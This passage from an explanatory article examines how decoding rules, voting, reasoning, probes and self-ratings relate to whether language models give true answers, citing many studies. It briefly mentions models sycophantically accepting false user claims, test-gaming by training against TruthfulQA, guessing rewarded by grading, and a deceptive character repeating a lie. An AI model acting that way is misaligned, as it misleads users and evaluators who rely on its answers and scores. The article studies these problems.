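| Vote among 15 | 79% | 21% | 86% |
| Vote among 101 | 98% | 2% | over 99.9% |
| Greedy decoding | 100% | 0% | 100% |

In the last two columns, a single draw from the model is right equally often. Voting among 15 samples halves that accuracy when the wrong samples give the same answer and doubles it when they give different ones. When a false answer is the most probable, a single random draw is the most accurate rule in the table, but it is still wrong 60% of the time.

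On hard questions, a model's most probable answer is often false. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) cites a study by Bahuguna of two small models on GPQA-Diamond, a graduate-level science test. Voting across sampled answers lowered the chance of a right answer on 56.6% of the questions for one model and 65.7% for the other. Some of those losses must be small, because a model that answers a question correctly in 5% of samples can lose at most five percentage points.

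### Misconceptions in the training text

A falsehood that many people write can become a base model's most probable answer. Lin and colleagues call such answers imitative falsehoods, and they built TruthfulQA in 2021 to provoke them. The test has 817 questions in 38 categories, including health, law and conspiracies. When they asked GPT-3 what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot, it wrongly answered that you may develop arthritis.

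All the written answers came from greedy decoding, but the decoding rule was not the main problem. Lin and colleagues also ran a version of the test in which the models wrote nothing. They compared the probabilities each model gave to listed true and false answers, and no model did significantly better than random guessing.

Larger models were usually less truthful. The largest model in the GPT-Neo/J family scored 17% lower than one about 60 times smaller. When the question was what happens if you smash a mirror, a mid-sized GPT-3's answer was that it shatters into a million pieces, while the largest GPT-3's answer was seven years of bad luck. Larger models did better on questions with the same phrasing but no misconception behind them. This fits the explanation that a larger model learns its training text more accurately, including the myths in it.

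The scores don't estimate how often models repeat myths in ordinary use, because Lin and colleagues tested draft questions on GPT-3 and threw out those it consistently answered correctly over several random samples. This left 437 questions, and they used what they had learned to write the other 380.

TruthfulQA is now mostly of historical interest. *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA* (2025) reports that the most capable models now often score highest, and that even among base models, larger ones no longer seem to do worse. Tuned models score well above base models of similar general ability. The paper attributes this partly to tuning for truthfulness, and notes that developers may use TruthfulQA or similar questions as a target. A high score today may therefore reflect training against the myths in TruthfulQA, and it is weak evidence of how a model handles myths that no test covers.

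The multiple-choice format has a separate flaw. *Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, 2025) showed that a simple decision tree could reach 79.6% accuracy without seeing the questions, because the answers contain clues. TruthfulQA's makers responded with a version that offers one true and one false answer of similar length. Nearly all models scored higher on it than on the old version, which suggests that they hadn't been relying on the extra options for clues. But some clues remain in the wording. *Judging by the Cover* (2026) reports that surface features alone were enough to rank a true answer above a false one about 72% of the time across 790 pairs. For the 476 pairs left after cleaning, the figure was 53%, close to the 50% expected by chance.

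### Conventions and habits

A false answer can also be the most probable one because it follows from an assumption that is usually right. Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, examined GPQA questions on which four models from different developers all gave the same wrong answer. On one question, all four reported a thermochemical quantity in the default textbook unit. On another, they attributed an absorption line to its most common astrophysical source.

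The format of a test can also make a false answer the most probable one. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions. All 15 failed a question about the composition of Congress whose correct answer was "none" of the options, and another whose correct answer was "both". The models tended to choose a specific, plausible option instead. In a study by Ding that Althoubi describes, the accuracy of majority votes fell from 50% to 29% when the options were reordered, so some of the agreement had come from the positions of the options.

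### Scattered errors and one false rule

Picking the most probable output would be more helpful if training favoured true answers over false ones when the data contain both. Krestnikov (2026) tested whether it does in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* by training small models from scratch on mathematical problems. Each problem appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. The errors were random in one condition, while in the other every wrong solution to a given type of problem followed the same false rule.

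Krestnikov measured the correct solution's share of the probability, compared with every wrong solution that the error generator could have produced:

$$\text{share} = \frac{P(\text{correct})}{P(\text{correct}) + \sum_i P(\text{false}_i)}$$

A model that only reproduced the frequencies in its training data would score 50%. The table also shows how often greedy decoding solved new problems.

| Parameters | Share, random errors | Share, one false rule | Greedy accuracy, random errors | Greedy accuracy, one false rule |
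|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 18.6% | 43.5% | 31.1% | 20.8% |
| 12 million | 31.6% | 45.8% | 46.7% | 31.7% |
| 26 million | 44.1% | 46.4% | 50.5% | 36.1% |
| 86 million | 59.0% | 48.8% | 52.8% | 35.5% |

Only the largest of these models favored true solutions when the errors were random, and none did when the errors followed one false rule. The scores just below 50% with the false rule arose mainly because the false solutions were slightly shorter. The smallest models' shares were very low partly because these models tended to give probability to wrong solutions that never appeared in training.

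Greedy decoding did better with random errors at every size, even where the model had no overall preference for the truth. A likely reason, as in the voting example, is that when the probability of error is split among many wrong answers, the correct answer can be the most probable with less than half of the total. This splitting could explain much of the apparent truthfulness of a most probable answer.

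The contrast held in models of up to 3.08 billion parameters. The correct share was 54.5% to 56.8% with random errors and 49.3% to 50.7% with one false rule. In another condition, a visible digit in the problem determined which wrong answer appeared, a pattern the models could learn. The correct share fell to between 43% and 45%, though the correct answer was still more probable than the particular wrong one used in training.

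Frequency also mattered. When the false rule supplied 60% of the solutions instead of half, the models preferred the false solution in 72% of pairs. When it supplied 80%, they preferred the false solution in 90% of pairs. A myth that most of the training text repeats in a consistent form would have the advantages of both frequency and consistency.

Krestnikov had earlier argued that models favour the truth because it is easier to compress, but withdrew that claim after finding that the original measure credited the truth whenever errors were split. In one unexplained exception, when a single false rule changed only the first multiplication in a solution, the correct share was 55.6% in the 86-million-parameter model. The main tests all used mathematics, and even the largest models were tiny by current standards, so the result shows what can happen in training but doesn't measure how often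 it happens with facts.

### Errors repeated in every sample

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) looked for self-consistent errors in tuned models. They call an error self-consistent if the greedy answer is wrong and 15 random samples all have the same meaning as that answer. Neither greedy decoding nor voting among those samples can correct such an error.

In one study, nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters answered trivia and school science questions. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but about as many self-consistent errors, where the same wrong answer recurs across samples, or slightly more. So as the models improved, a growing share of their remaining errors were self-consistent ones, which voting can't fix.

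The definition depends on the sampling temperature, which was 0.5. Suppose a wrong one-token answer has a probability of 0.8 at a temperature of 1, and the only alternative has 0.2. Fifteen draws would all give the wrong answer about 4% of the time. At a temperature of 0.5, the wrong answer's probability rises to 0.94, and all 15 draws would give it about 40% of the time. Some of the errors that Tan and colleagues counted may therefore be on questions that the model would sometimes answer correctly at a higher temperature.

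Self-consistent errors are also hard to detect. Semantic entropy measures how much sampled answers differ in meaning. When Llama-3.1-8B's errors on the science questions varied across samples, a wrong answer had higher entropy than a right one 88% of the time. For self-consistent errors the figure was 46%, slightly worse than guessing. This is almost unavoidable, because self-consistent errors are defined as those whose samples don't differ. A classifier that used the model's internal activations reached 79% on these errors, and adding activations from a second model given the same answer raised this to 87%.

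Newer models make such errors too. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) tested two models on 99 trivia questions and checked every apparent error by hand. DeepSeek Flash got nine wrong and repeated four of those errors in all three extra samples. Claude Sonnet 5 got eight wrong and repeated two in all three. The models' stated confidence separated right from wrong answers better than agreement among the three samples did. But with so few errors and samples, this is weak evidence against the larger studies in which answer frequency was better calibrated than stated confidence.

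Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, asked, when a model's repeated samples agree on a wrong answer, how much of that agreement comes from a stable tendency to give a particular wrong answer to each question. They estimated that tendency from some batches of samples, then simulated independent draws to see how much agreement it would produce in another batch. For five open models, it accounted for nearly all the agreement. For GPT-4.1, it accounted for 81% to 93% on GPQA-Diamond and 59% to 78% on the AIME mathematics competition. That model's samples came from a different procedure, so GPT-4.1's lower figures may not reflect a difference between the models.

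When the stable preference fully explains the false answer, samples behave like the independent draws in the voting example, so taking more of them only makes the false answer more likely to win the vote.

### How reasoning concentrates errors

Many current models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. Althoubi tested how this affects wrong answers in Qwen3, an open model family in which reasoning can be switched on or off without changing the weights. The comparison used models with 8 and 32 billion parameters, and four models from the Olmo and Gemma families served as a wider check. Each of the eight model configurations answered 1,171 problems eight times at a temperature of 0.6, giving 74,944 samples.

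For each problem, Althoubi computed a collision index, the chance that two wrong answers picked at random are the same. If a model gives $n$ wrong answers and $n_a$ of them are the particular answer $a$, then

$$C = \sum_a \frac{n_a(n_a - 1)}{n(n-1)}$$

Suppose five of eight samples are wrong, with three giving 12 and two giving 15. The index is $(3 \times 2 + 2 \times 1)/(5 \times 4) = 0.4$. It would be 1 if all five matched and 0 if no two matched. The table shows the index averaged over all problems with at least two wrong answers.

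| Test | 8B, reasoning off | 8B, reasoning on | 32B, reasoning off | 32B, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 0.379 | 0.509 | 0.297 | 0.487 |
| AIME (mathematics) | 0.141 | 0.263 | 0.096 | 0.193 |
| AMC (mathematics) | 0.218 | 0.253 | 0.163 | 0.594 |
| GPQA-Diamond (four options) | 0.650 | 0.771 | 0.609 | 0.744 |
| MMLU-Pro (ten options) | 0.601 | 0.748 | 0.590 | 0.771 |

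In all ten comparisons, wrong answers matched each other more often when reasoning was on. If reasoning made no difference and the comparisons were independent, this would happen by chance about once in 1,000 tries. The comparisons aren't fully independent, because the same two models appear in all of them. Several of the individual differences are also within the margin of error, so the main evidence is the consistency across comparisons.

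Reasoning also makes a model more accurate, which could have distorted the comparison. On MATH-500, the 8B model gave at least two wrong answers on 117 problems without reasoning and on only 25 with it. Those 25 might be problems with one especially tempting wrong answer. Althoubi therefore repeated the comparison using only problems with at least two wrong answers in both settings. Reasoning still raised the index in all nine usable comparisons, by a median of 0.124 instead of 0.133. The tenth comparison had only seven such problems, too few to use.

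Althoubi also counted distinct answers. On MATH-500, the 8B model gave 339 with reasoning and 522 without. This is weaker evidence of concentration, because a model that makes fewer errors usually produces fewer distinct answers anyway.

More concentrated errors should make voting less useful, but relative to their room for improvement, the reasoning configurations gained at least as much from voting as the others. On MATH-500, voting among eight samples closed a quarter of the gap between single-sample accuracy and 100% for both groups. The four reasoning configurations gained only 1.1 percentage points, compared with 3.5 for the four others, because they were already right about 95% of the time. On the other four tests, voting closed 16% of the gap for the reasoning configurations and 9% for the others.

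Reasoning made voting less likely to help on each problem at risk, but voting gains survived because reasoning also left fewer such problems. Voting rarely gives a wrong answer to a problem that a model mostly gets right, so Althoubi counted as at risk the problems on which fewer than half of the samples were correct. These made up 36.9% of problems on average with reasoning off and 13.6% with reasoning on, and the share fell in all ten comparisons.

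The first half of that explanation has less support. Among problems where only a minority of samples were right, voting produced the right answer 9.8% of the time for reasoning configurations and 14.4% for the others. The difference is in the expected direction but could be due to chance.

Althoubi tried seven ways of giving more weight to confident answers across the eight configurations and five tests, and none of the 280 combinations was significantly better than a plain majority vote. The token probability of the final answer could also be misleading. In a formula that combined six signals, a higher probability counted in favour of the 8B model's answer when reasoning was off, but against it when reasoning was on. This may be because the reasoning has already settled the answer by the time the model writes it, so a high probability shows how firmly the model is committed to the answer,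 not how likely the answer is to be right.

These tests involved mathematics and multiple-choice exams. They don't show whether reasoning also concentrates errors when a model recalls a single fact.

### Asking several models

If one model keeps repeating an error, a different model might not share it. Tan and colleagues found some support for this. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error.

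In the Colombian law test, the majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right on 90.5%. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Manrique and colleagues conclude that majority voting doesn't help because the models fail together.

That conclusion is too strong. The vote beat 11 of the 15 models and was about ten points above their average of 74.6%. It also gave the weakest model, at 57.7%, the same weight as the strongest. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, which Manrique and colleagues take to mean that the group "knows" the answers. But 15 models guessing at random among four options would include at least one right answer 98.7% of the time.

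A majority vote can be less accurate than the best model in the group just because the models differ in accuracy. Suppose three models answer yes-or-no questions and their errors are independent. If each is right 80% of the time, the majority is right 89.6% of the time. If one is right 90% of the time and the other two 60%, the majority is right only 79.2% of the time.

Errors that coincide reduce the value of each extra vote. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured this for models that judge which of two replies is better. If $n$ judges have an average error correlation of $\rho$, they carry about as much independent information as

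$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent judges. Ten judges based on five small open models had a correlation of 0.21, which makes them worth about 3.5. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were worth only 1.4. They all erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

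Adding weaker models with different errors doesn't necessarily help. A panel of 11 strong and weak judges had an effective size of 3.8, but its majority vote was correct 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three strongest judges alone. Judging replies also differs from answering questions, because when there are only two options, any two judges that are wrong must choose the same one.

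Liu makes the best case for voting across models. In one experiment, Qwen3-235B wrote 12 solutions to each problem, and Liu compared ways of choosing among them. On the 2024 AIME, choosing the answer favoured by a panel of models from different developers scored 56.7%, while a majority vote among the 12 solutions scored 36.7%. The test has only 30 problems, so the difference is six problems. On 674 olympiad problems, the panel scored 72.6% and the majority vote 65.4%. On GPQA, the difference was 2.6 points, which could be chance.

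Panels of different models may do better partly because some of the models are more accurate, so Liu also compared panels of equal size and average accuracy. Panels of different models still beat repeated samples from one model by 12.5 to 16.7 points on the 2024 AIME. The average correlation between errors was 0.47 for models from different developers, 0.52 for models from the same family and 0.68 for repeated samples from one model.

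These results don't contradict the Colombian test, because the comparisons differ. Liu compared a panel with repeated samples from one model, while Manrique and colleagues compared a panel with the best of 15 very unequal models. Liu accepts that a vote doesn't beat the best member of a very unequal panel, but points out that users often don't know which model is best.

The type of question also matters. A wrong calculation can end in almost any number, whereas a multiple-choice question has only a few wrong options, and a common misconception may lead to just one wrong answer. In Liu's model of voting, the chance that all $M$ models give the same wrong answer is the chance that they are all wrong, multiplied by $s^M$, where $s$ is the probability that a wrong model picks the most popular wrong answer. If four models are all wrong at once on 20% of questions, they give the same wrong answer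 on 8.2% of all questions when $s = 0.8$, but on only 0.16% when $s = 0.3$.

This also helps explain why Tan and colleagues' 9.6% is much lower than the other figures. They used open questions and counted a case as no overlap if the second model was right or inconsistent. Manrique and colleagues' 87% covers only models that had already failed, on questions with three wrong options. Zhang and colleagues cite a study of more than 350 models in which two models that were both wrong gave the same answer 60% of the time.

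A unanimous panel is therefore much stronger evidence on some subjects than on others. When Liu's four models all agreed, they were right 99.5% of the time on MATH-500, 76.9% on GPQA and 70.2% on MMLU-Pro. The GPQA figure may be an underestimate, because the panel's overall score of about 36% on that benchmark is oddly low. In Althoubi's tests, the far smaller Qwen3-8B answered 53% of the same questions correctly in at least half of its samples, even with reasoning off.

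## Deciding which output counts as the model's answer

To judge whether a model's answer is false, we first have to decide which of its outputs is the answer. It could be the text greedy decoding produces, the most frequent meaning among random samples, the answer the model rates most likely to be true when asked, or the whole set of probabilities. These usually agree on easy questions, but on hard ones a model can be right by one definition and wrong by another.

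### Four readings of one question

Suppose someone asks a model for the capital of Myanmar. The correct answer is Naypyidaw, which replaced Yangon (also called Rangoon) in the 2000s. This made-up example treats each reply as a single choice. The last column gives the probability that the model outputs "yes" when the user shows it that reply and asks whether it is true.

| Reply | Probability | Self-rated truth |
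|---|---|---|
| Mandalay | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Yangon | 0.24 | 0.45 |
| Naypyidaw | 0.18 | 0.85 |
| Rangoon | 0.16 | 0.40 |
| I don't know | 0.07 | – |
| I'm not sure | 0.05 | – |

Greedy decoding returns Mandalay. The most frequent meaning is Yangon, with 40% across its two names. Naypyidaw has the highest of the model's own ratings. The whole distribution doesn't yield a single city, because no meaning has a majority and the spread is equivalent to about 3.6 equally likely answers.

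Users see the greedy text at temperature zero, so it is the right output to check in a product that runs at that setting. The most frequent meaning depends less on wording, and users who sample will see it more often than any other meaning. Self-rating can pick out a true answer that the model seldom produces, but someone has to propose that answer first. The ratings may also contradict each other. Here, Yangon and Rangoon get different ratings even though they are the same city, and the ratings for three cities add up to about 1.5 even though only one can be the capital.

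Unlike a single reply, the whole distribution shows how uncertain the choice is. But estimates of that uncertainty also depend on the decoding rule. In *Decoding Uncertainty*, Hashimoto, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2025) found that contrastive search, which penalises tokens that resemble earlier ones, gave better estimates on average across preference-tuned models. The benefit was less consistent in models with only supervised tuning.

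### A base model predicts many writers

A base model learns from text by people who disagree with one another. To predict how a text continues, it has to allow for every kind of writer who might have produced the text so far. In simplified form, if $w$ is a kind of writer, the probability of an answer $a$ to a question $x$ is

$$P(a \mid x) = \sum_w P(w \mid x)\, P(a \mid x, w)$$

Suppose a model is asked for the capital of Australia, and it predicts a 70% chance that the writer of the answer is guessing and a 30% chance that the writer is a geographer. Guessers write "Sydney" 80% of the time and "Canberra" the rest, while geographers always write "Canberra". "Sydney" is then the most probable answer, at 56%. If the same question appears in what looks like an atlas, and the chance of a geographer rises to 60%, "Canberra" becomes the most probable answer, at 68%. The model is the same in both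 cases, and only its prediction of who is writing has changed.

Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, demonstrated this with an invented encyclopedia. Some of its writers believed one set of statements, some believed another, and some believed everything in both sets, including the contradictions. Andreas trained a small recurrent network on 10,000 articles of ten statements each, without indicating who wrote which. Of the articles the network generated, 31% fitted the first kind of writer, 33% the second and 36% only the third. A simple classifier identified the kind of writer from the network's internal state at the fifth token with 98% accuracy. When Andreas started the network from the average state for the first kind of writer, 89% of what it produced fitted that kind.

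The network's articles therefore contradicted one another, although many were internally consistent. Andreas concludes that there is no reason to expect such a model as a whole to hold a belief about any given statement.

Even with greedy decoding, a model's answer depends on who is supposed to be speaking. Andreas gave an early tuned version of GPT-3 a story in which Pat watches someone drop a bowling ball and a leaf in a vacuum chamber. When the story introduced Pat as a physicist, the greedy continuation had Pat predict that both would fall at the same rate. When the story said Pat had never seen the demonstration, the continuation had Pat predict that the ball would land first, then explained why this was wrong. Both answers are reasonable predictions of what Pat would say, rather than the model's own claims about physics.

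Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds make a similar point in *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023), using the game of twenty questions. A user asks a chatbot to think of an object, asks yes-or-no questions and finally asks what the object was. If the user regenerates the final reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that also fits all the earlier answers. Unless it had recorded an object earlier, perhaps in hidden notes, it had never chosen one.

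They also suggest regenerating an answer to tell two kinds of falsehood apart. An invented answer changes from one sample to the next, while an answer based on wrong information in the model's weights stays much the same. For example, a model trained before Argentina won the 2022 World Cup would keep naming France as champions. When researchers at OpenAI and Georgia Tech asked DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of one of them, and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts, so by this test it invented them. The test can miss deliberate deception, though, because a model playing a deceptive character might repeat the same lie until the context changed.

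A base model's most probable answer can still be evidence about the world, much like a survey of informed writers, although it isn't an assertion by the model. If most of the likely writers know the answer, the typical continuation is true. Nakkiran and colleagues found that base models' answer frequencies matched their accuracy well on direct factual questions.

### Reading a tuned model's reply as its answer

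*Express Your Doubts* (2025) distinguishes predicting how a text continues from choosing a response, which is what tuning trains a model to do. It explains that a model trained to respond should concentrate probability on its best guess, so the probability of that guess should be higher than its chance of being right. A probability near 100% then identifies the chosen reply but doesn't mean that the reply is almost certainly true.

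Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue in *The Persona Selection Model* that a base model learns to simulate many characters, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. If so, it makes sense to read a reply as the Assistant's answer. They are unsure how complete this account is. Shanahan and colleagues, who wrote mainly about base models, also left open how much tuning changes what they describe.

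The Assistant's answers can be poor evidence of what the model has learned. In one experiment that Marks and colleagues describe, training a model to use archaic names for birds also led it to say that the United States has 38 states, which was last true in 1889. They attribute this to the training making the model more likely to answer as a nineteenth-century speaker. Human habits can also carry over into the Assistant's replies. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote about "our ancestors" when explaining why humans crave sugar, and a Claude model running a vending business told a customer that it would deliver products in person.

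A reply can also reflect the preferences used in training. Dierking and colleagues trained models towards one side of questions about values. They found that some models no longer chose the opposing answer from a list but could still argue for it in their own words. Training models only to recognise which view each answer expressed restored much of their ability to take the opposing side, and mostly left their default answers unchanged. These results concern values, but they show that a model's ability to give another answer can change while its default reply stays the same.

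Refusals can also be defaults. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave ten tuned models a mixture of answerable and unanswerable questions. They trained a small classifier on the activity of the few components that most affected whether a model answered, typically about 5% of the total. When the classifier determined whether to answer, instead of the model's own output, needless abstentions fell to about 40% of their previous number. "Answerable" here means only that the question had an answer, so some of these models might have answered wrongly. Still, declining to answer doesn't always mean that a model lacks the information.

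### True answers that models hardly ever produce

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, tested whether models hold facts that their outputs don't reveal. They define knowledge by ranking. Given a way $S$ of scoring answers, take every pair of a correct answer $a$ and a plausible wrong one $\tilde a$. The model's knowledge of the fact is the share of the pairs in which the correct answer scores higher:

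$$K = \frac{1}{|\Omega|} \sum_{(a,\tilde a) \in \Omega} \mathbf{1}\left[S(a) > S(\tilde a)\right]$$

where $\Omega$ is the set of pairs. They compared scores based on output probability and self-rated truth with a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activations. If the probe ranks answers better than any score based on output probabilities, they call the difference hidden knowledge.

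The following scores come from asking Google's Gemma 2 9B which company produces the Volvo B58. The B58 is a Volvo bus, but BMW makes an engine with the same name.

| Answer | Correct? | Output probability | Self-rated truth | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
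| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| Pairs ranked correctly | | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

"Volvo Buses" never appeared in 1,000 random samples, although the probe ranked it first. Self-rating put it level with a wrong answer.

Across about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, the probe beat every other score for all three models tested. Its average advantage over the best alternative was 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama 3 8B to 57% for Gemma. On 9% of questions, the probe ranked the true answer above every wrong candidate even though the model hadn't produced it once in 1,000 samples. An answer with a probability above 0.3% would have appeared about 95% of the time, so most of these answers must have been very improbable.

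This matters less for accuracy than it might seem, because a program can only choose among the answers it has. The next table shows results averaged over the three models.

| How the program chooses the answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One random sample | 13.3% |
| Greedy decoding | 21.2% |
| Most frequent of 1,000 samples | 22.0% |
| Most probable text among the samples | 22.3% |
| Highest probe score among the samples | 23.7% |
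| Highest probe score, with the true answer added | 32.0% |
| Perfect choice among the samples | 44.3% |

The probe gained 2.5 points over greedy decoding. It gained another 8.3 points only when the experimenters supplied the missing true answers, which no real user could do. The experimenters also trained the probe on labelled answers to other questions about the same four relations. Its success shows that the activations contain information that separates true answers from false ones, but not that the model uses this information when it replies.

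In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap in much stronger models without looking at activations. They tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. A fact counted as encoded if the model usually gave it in at least one of two tests that showed the text leading up to it in the original article. It counted as known only if the model usually answered all four questions about it correctly, including two that reversed the fact. For example, one question might ask where Oasis played their first gig, and the reverse would ask which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro encoded 95% to 98% of the facts, but without reasoning they failed to recall 26% to 34%.

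Part of that gap may come from the definitions. If a model passed each test independently 90% of the time, it would pass at least one of the two encoding tests 99% of the time, but all four questions only 66% of the time. The results on reversed questions are harder to explain this way. GPT-5 recalled 83% of encoded facts when the question followed the original order and 74% when it was reversed. None of the 13 models did worse on reversed questions when they only had to pick the answer from a list.

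Reasoning before answering recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that reasoning models encoded but couldn't recall directly. *Thinking to Recall* (2026) traces part of this benefit to related facts that a model writes while reasoning, which make the right answer easier to reach. When these intermediate claims are false, the final answer is more likely to be false too. A model's most probable answer may therefore change when reasoning is switched on, even though its weights stay the same.

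### How far to trust a model's own verdict

The same model can produce an answer and judge whether an answer is true, and the two results can disagree. Researchers call this mismatch the generator-validator gap. *RankAlign* (2025) measures it by correlating, across many candidate answers, the model's log-odds of producing each answer with its log-odds of saying "yes" to it. *The Consensus Game* (2023) looks for answers on which the two scores agree, while keeping both scores close to their starting values.

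Models are often better at judging answers than at generating them. In all 12 combinations of model and relation that Gekhman and colleagues tested, ranking answers by the model's own rating of their truth was more accurate than ranking them by output probability. *UQ* (2025), a test built from unsolved questions, reports that as models improve, their ability to check other models' answers to hard questions grows faster than their ability to answer them. But the best model at answering isn't always the best at checking. For example, OpenAI's o3 was a better checker than Gemini 2.5 Pro.

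Models are less reliable when they judge answers they have just given. In *The Riddle of Reflection* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 39% of a set of Indian riddles. When the experimenters asked whether its answers were right, it output "yes" for all of the right ones and more than 95% of the wrong ones. A "yes" therefore raised the chance that an answer was right only from 39% to 40%.

One possible cause is that the model's own reasoning sways its judgment. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026) found that showing a model the reasoning behind an answer could make it misjudge the answer, whether the answer was its own or another model's. A suggestion from the user may have a similar effect. *The Future of Facts* (2026) counts accepting a false statement such as "The capital of France is London" as a failure of verification, and links it to sycophancy.

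The wording of the request matters too. Meyer and colleagues kept each trivia answer fixed and used different but equivalent wordings to ask how likely it was to be true. Changing the wording alone moved between 4% and 9% of the ratings across a threshold of 0.8. The ratings could also be too low. DeepSeek Flash's ratings averaged 78%, but 91% of its answers were right. These results suggest that users who rely on such ratings should test their exact wording on questions with known answers.

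### When "I don't know" competes with an answer

People rarely publish text saying they don't know a stranger's birthday, so abstention is unlikely to be a base model's most probable reply. Tuned models abstain more often, but whether they abstain on a given question can depend on wording.

Nguyen and colleagues collected abstentions from their ten models and found 17 different opening tokens, including "I", "Unfortunately", "Unknown" and "Cannot". Suppose abstentions have a total probability of 0.45, one wrong date has 0.25 and other dates share 0.30. If every abstention begins with "I", that token has 0.45 and greedy decoding abstains. If the abstentions divide equally between "I", "Unfortunately" and "Unknown", each token has 0.15 and greedy decoding gives the wrong date. A vote that groups samples by meaning would favour abstention in both cases.

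Nguyen and colleagues measured whether a model preferred to answer or abstain by comparing the most probable opening of an abstention with the most probable opening of anything else. This preference matched what the model went on to do in 97.6% of cases. On average, the models preferred to answer 27% of the unanswerable questions, from 11% for the best model to 41% for the worst. But the preference for answering was stronger on an answerable question than on an unanswerable one about 81% of the time. The models' output probabilities therefore contained a useful signal that a question had no answer, but it was often too weak to make abstention the most probable reply.

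Grading may be one reason. Of the ten widely used tests examined in the OpenAI paper, nine give no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gives partial credit. On those nine, as with a checkable reward that counts only right answers, guessing is always a better strategy than abstaining, so developers who tune models for these tests are rewarding guesses. Access to a search engine doesn't change this, because guessing is still the better strategy whenever the search fails.

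The paper proposes that each test question state a confidence target $t$, with a penalty of $t/(1-t)$ for a wrong answer and a score of zero for abstaining. An answer with probability $p$ of being right then beats abstaining when

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} > 0, \qquad \text{which simplifies to} \qquad p > t$$

The penalty is 9 points at $t = 0.9$ and 3 points at $t = 0.75$, although the paper gives the second figure as 2. If a model's best guess is right 60% of the time, the best reply is that guess when $t$ is 0.5 and "I don't know" when $t$ is 0.75. The model has the same information in both cases, so "I don't know" is hard to interpret without knowing the threshold.

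Training can change that threshold. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that moderate rewards for "I don't know" significantly reduced wrong answers without severely harming performance, particularly in larger models. This supports the argument that incentives affect guessing, but doesn't show how much of the guessing in today's models comes from how tests score abstentions.

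### Which definition to use

For a user, the model's answer is the reply on the screen, because they will act on it. If they can ask several times, the meaning that comes up most often is a slightly better choice, and disagreement between replies is a good reason to check a source. It is also worth checking a reply that the model itself rates as wrong, but the riddle results show that a rating of "correct" may be almost no evidence that the reply is true.

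An evaluator should score the output that users will get, with the same prompt, decoding rule and reasoning setting. If the product samples at random, the score should be the average accuracy over many draws. On the Myanmar question, the greedy text scores 0%, the average draw scores 18%, and the answer with the highest self-rating scores 100%. Reporting 100% would be misleading unless the product also generates candidates, has the model rate them and shows the highest-rated one. Evaluators should also group abstentions by meaning when they count them, and state what penalty they told the model to expect.

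Researchers who study what a model believes need more than one reply. For a base model, they first have to specify which kind of writer the prompt suggests. For a tuned model, they can check whether an answer stays consistent when they reword the question, reverse it or change the supposed speaker, and whether it matches the model's self-ratings and the results of probes. If a model gives a false answer but reliably picks the true one from a list, the false answer shows what the model tells users, but not that it never learned the fact.

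## Testing whether a decoding change made answers more truthful

A fair test of a decoding rule changes only that rule. This is hard because the software that runs the model, the limit on reply length and even the load on a server can affect scores more than the decoding rule does. A test also has to count wrong answers separately from unanswered questions, since a new rule can increase both correct and wrong answers by leaving fewer questions unanswered.

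### The procedure

1. Fix the model version, prompt, hardware, token limit and inference software (the program that runs the model). Record every sampling setting, including the defaults.
2. Pick questions at random from a set with known answers, and add some that have no answer. Reserve a portion of both kinds for tuning.
3. Decide in advance which measure matters and how large a difference would be worth acting on.
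4. Run each sampled setting several times on every question, and run greedy decoding at least twice.
5. Sort each reply into right, wrong, abstained or unfinished, without telling the grader which setting produced it.
6. Compare the settings question by question, leaving out the tuning questions.

Mistakes in the first two steps are easy to miss. La Rosa took the first 50 questions of MMLU-Pro, which is sorted by subject, so all 50 were about business. *What We Observe as LLM Behavior Can Be a Side-effect* (Masoudian, Elchafei and colleagues, 2026) lists the default settings of several popular programs for running language models. vLLM stops after 16 tokens unless the user sets a higher limit, while Ollama has no limit. Ollama also penalised repeated tokens by default for all three models tested, so a temperature of zero would not always select the model's most probable token.

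### Four outcomes instead of one score

This invented example compares two settings on 1,000 answerable questions.

| Outcome | Old setting | New setting | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 520 | 560 | +40 |
| Wrong | 180 | 290 | +110 |
| Abstained | 260 | 140 | −120 |
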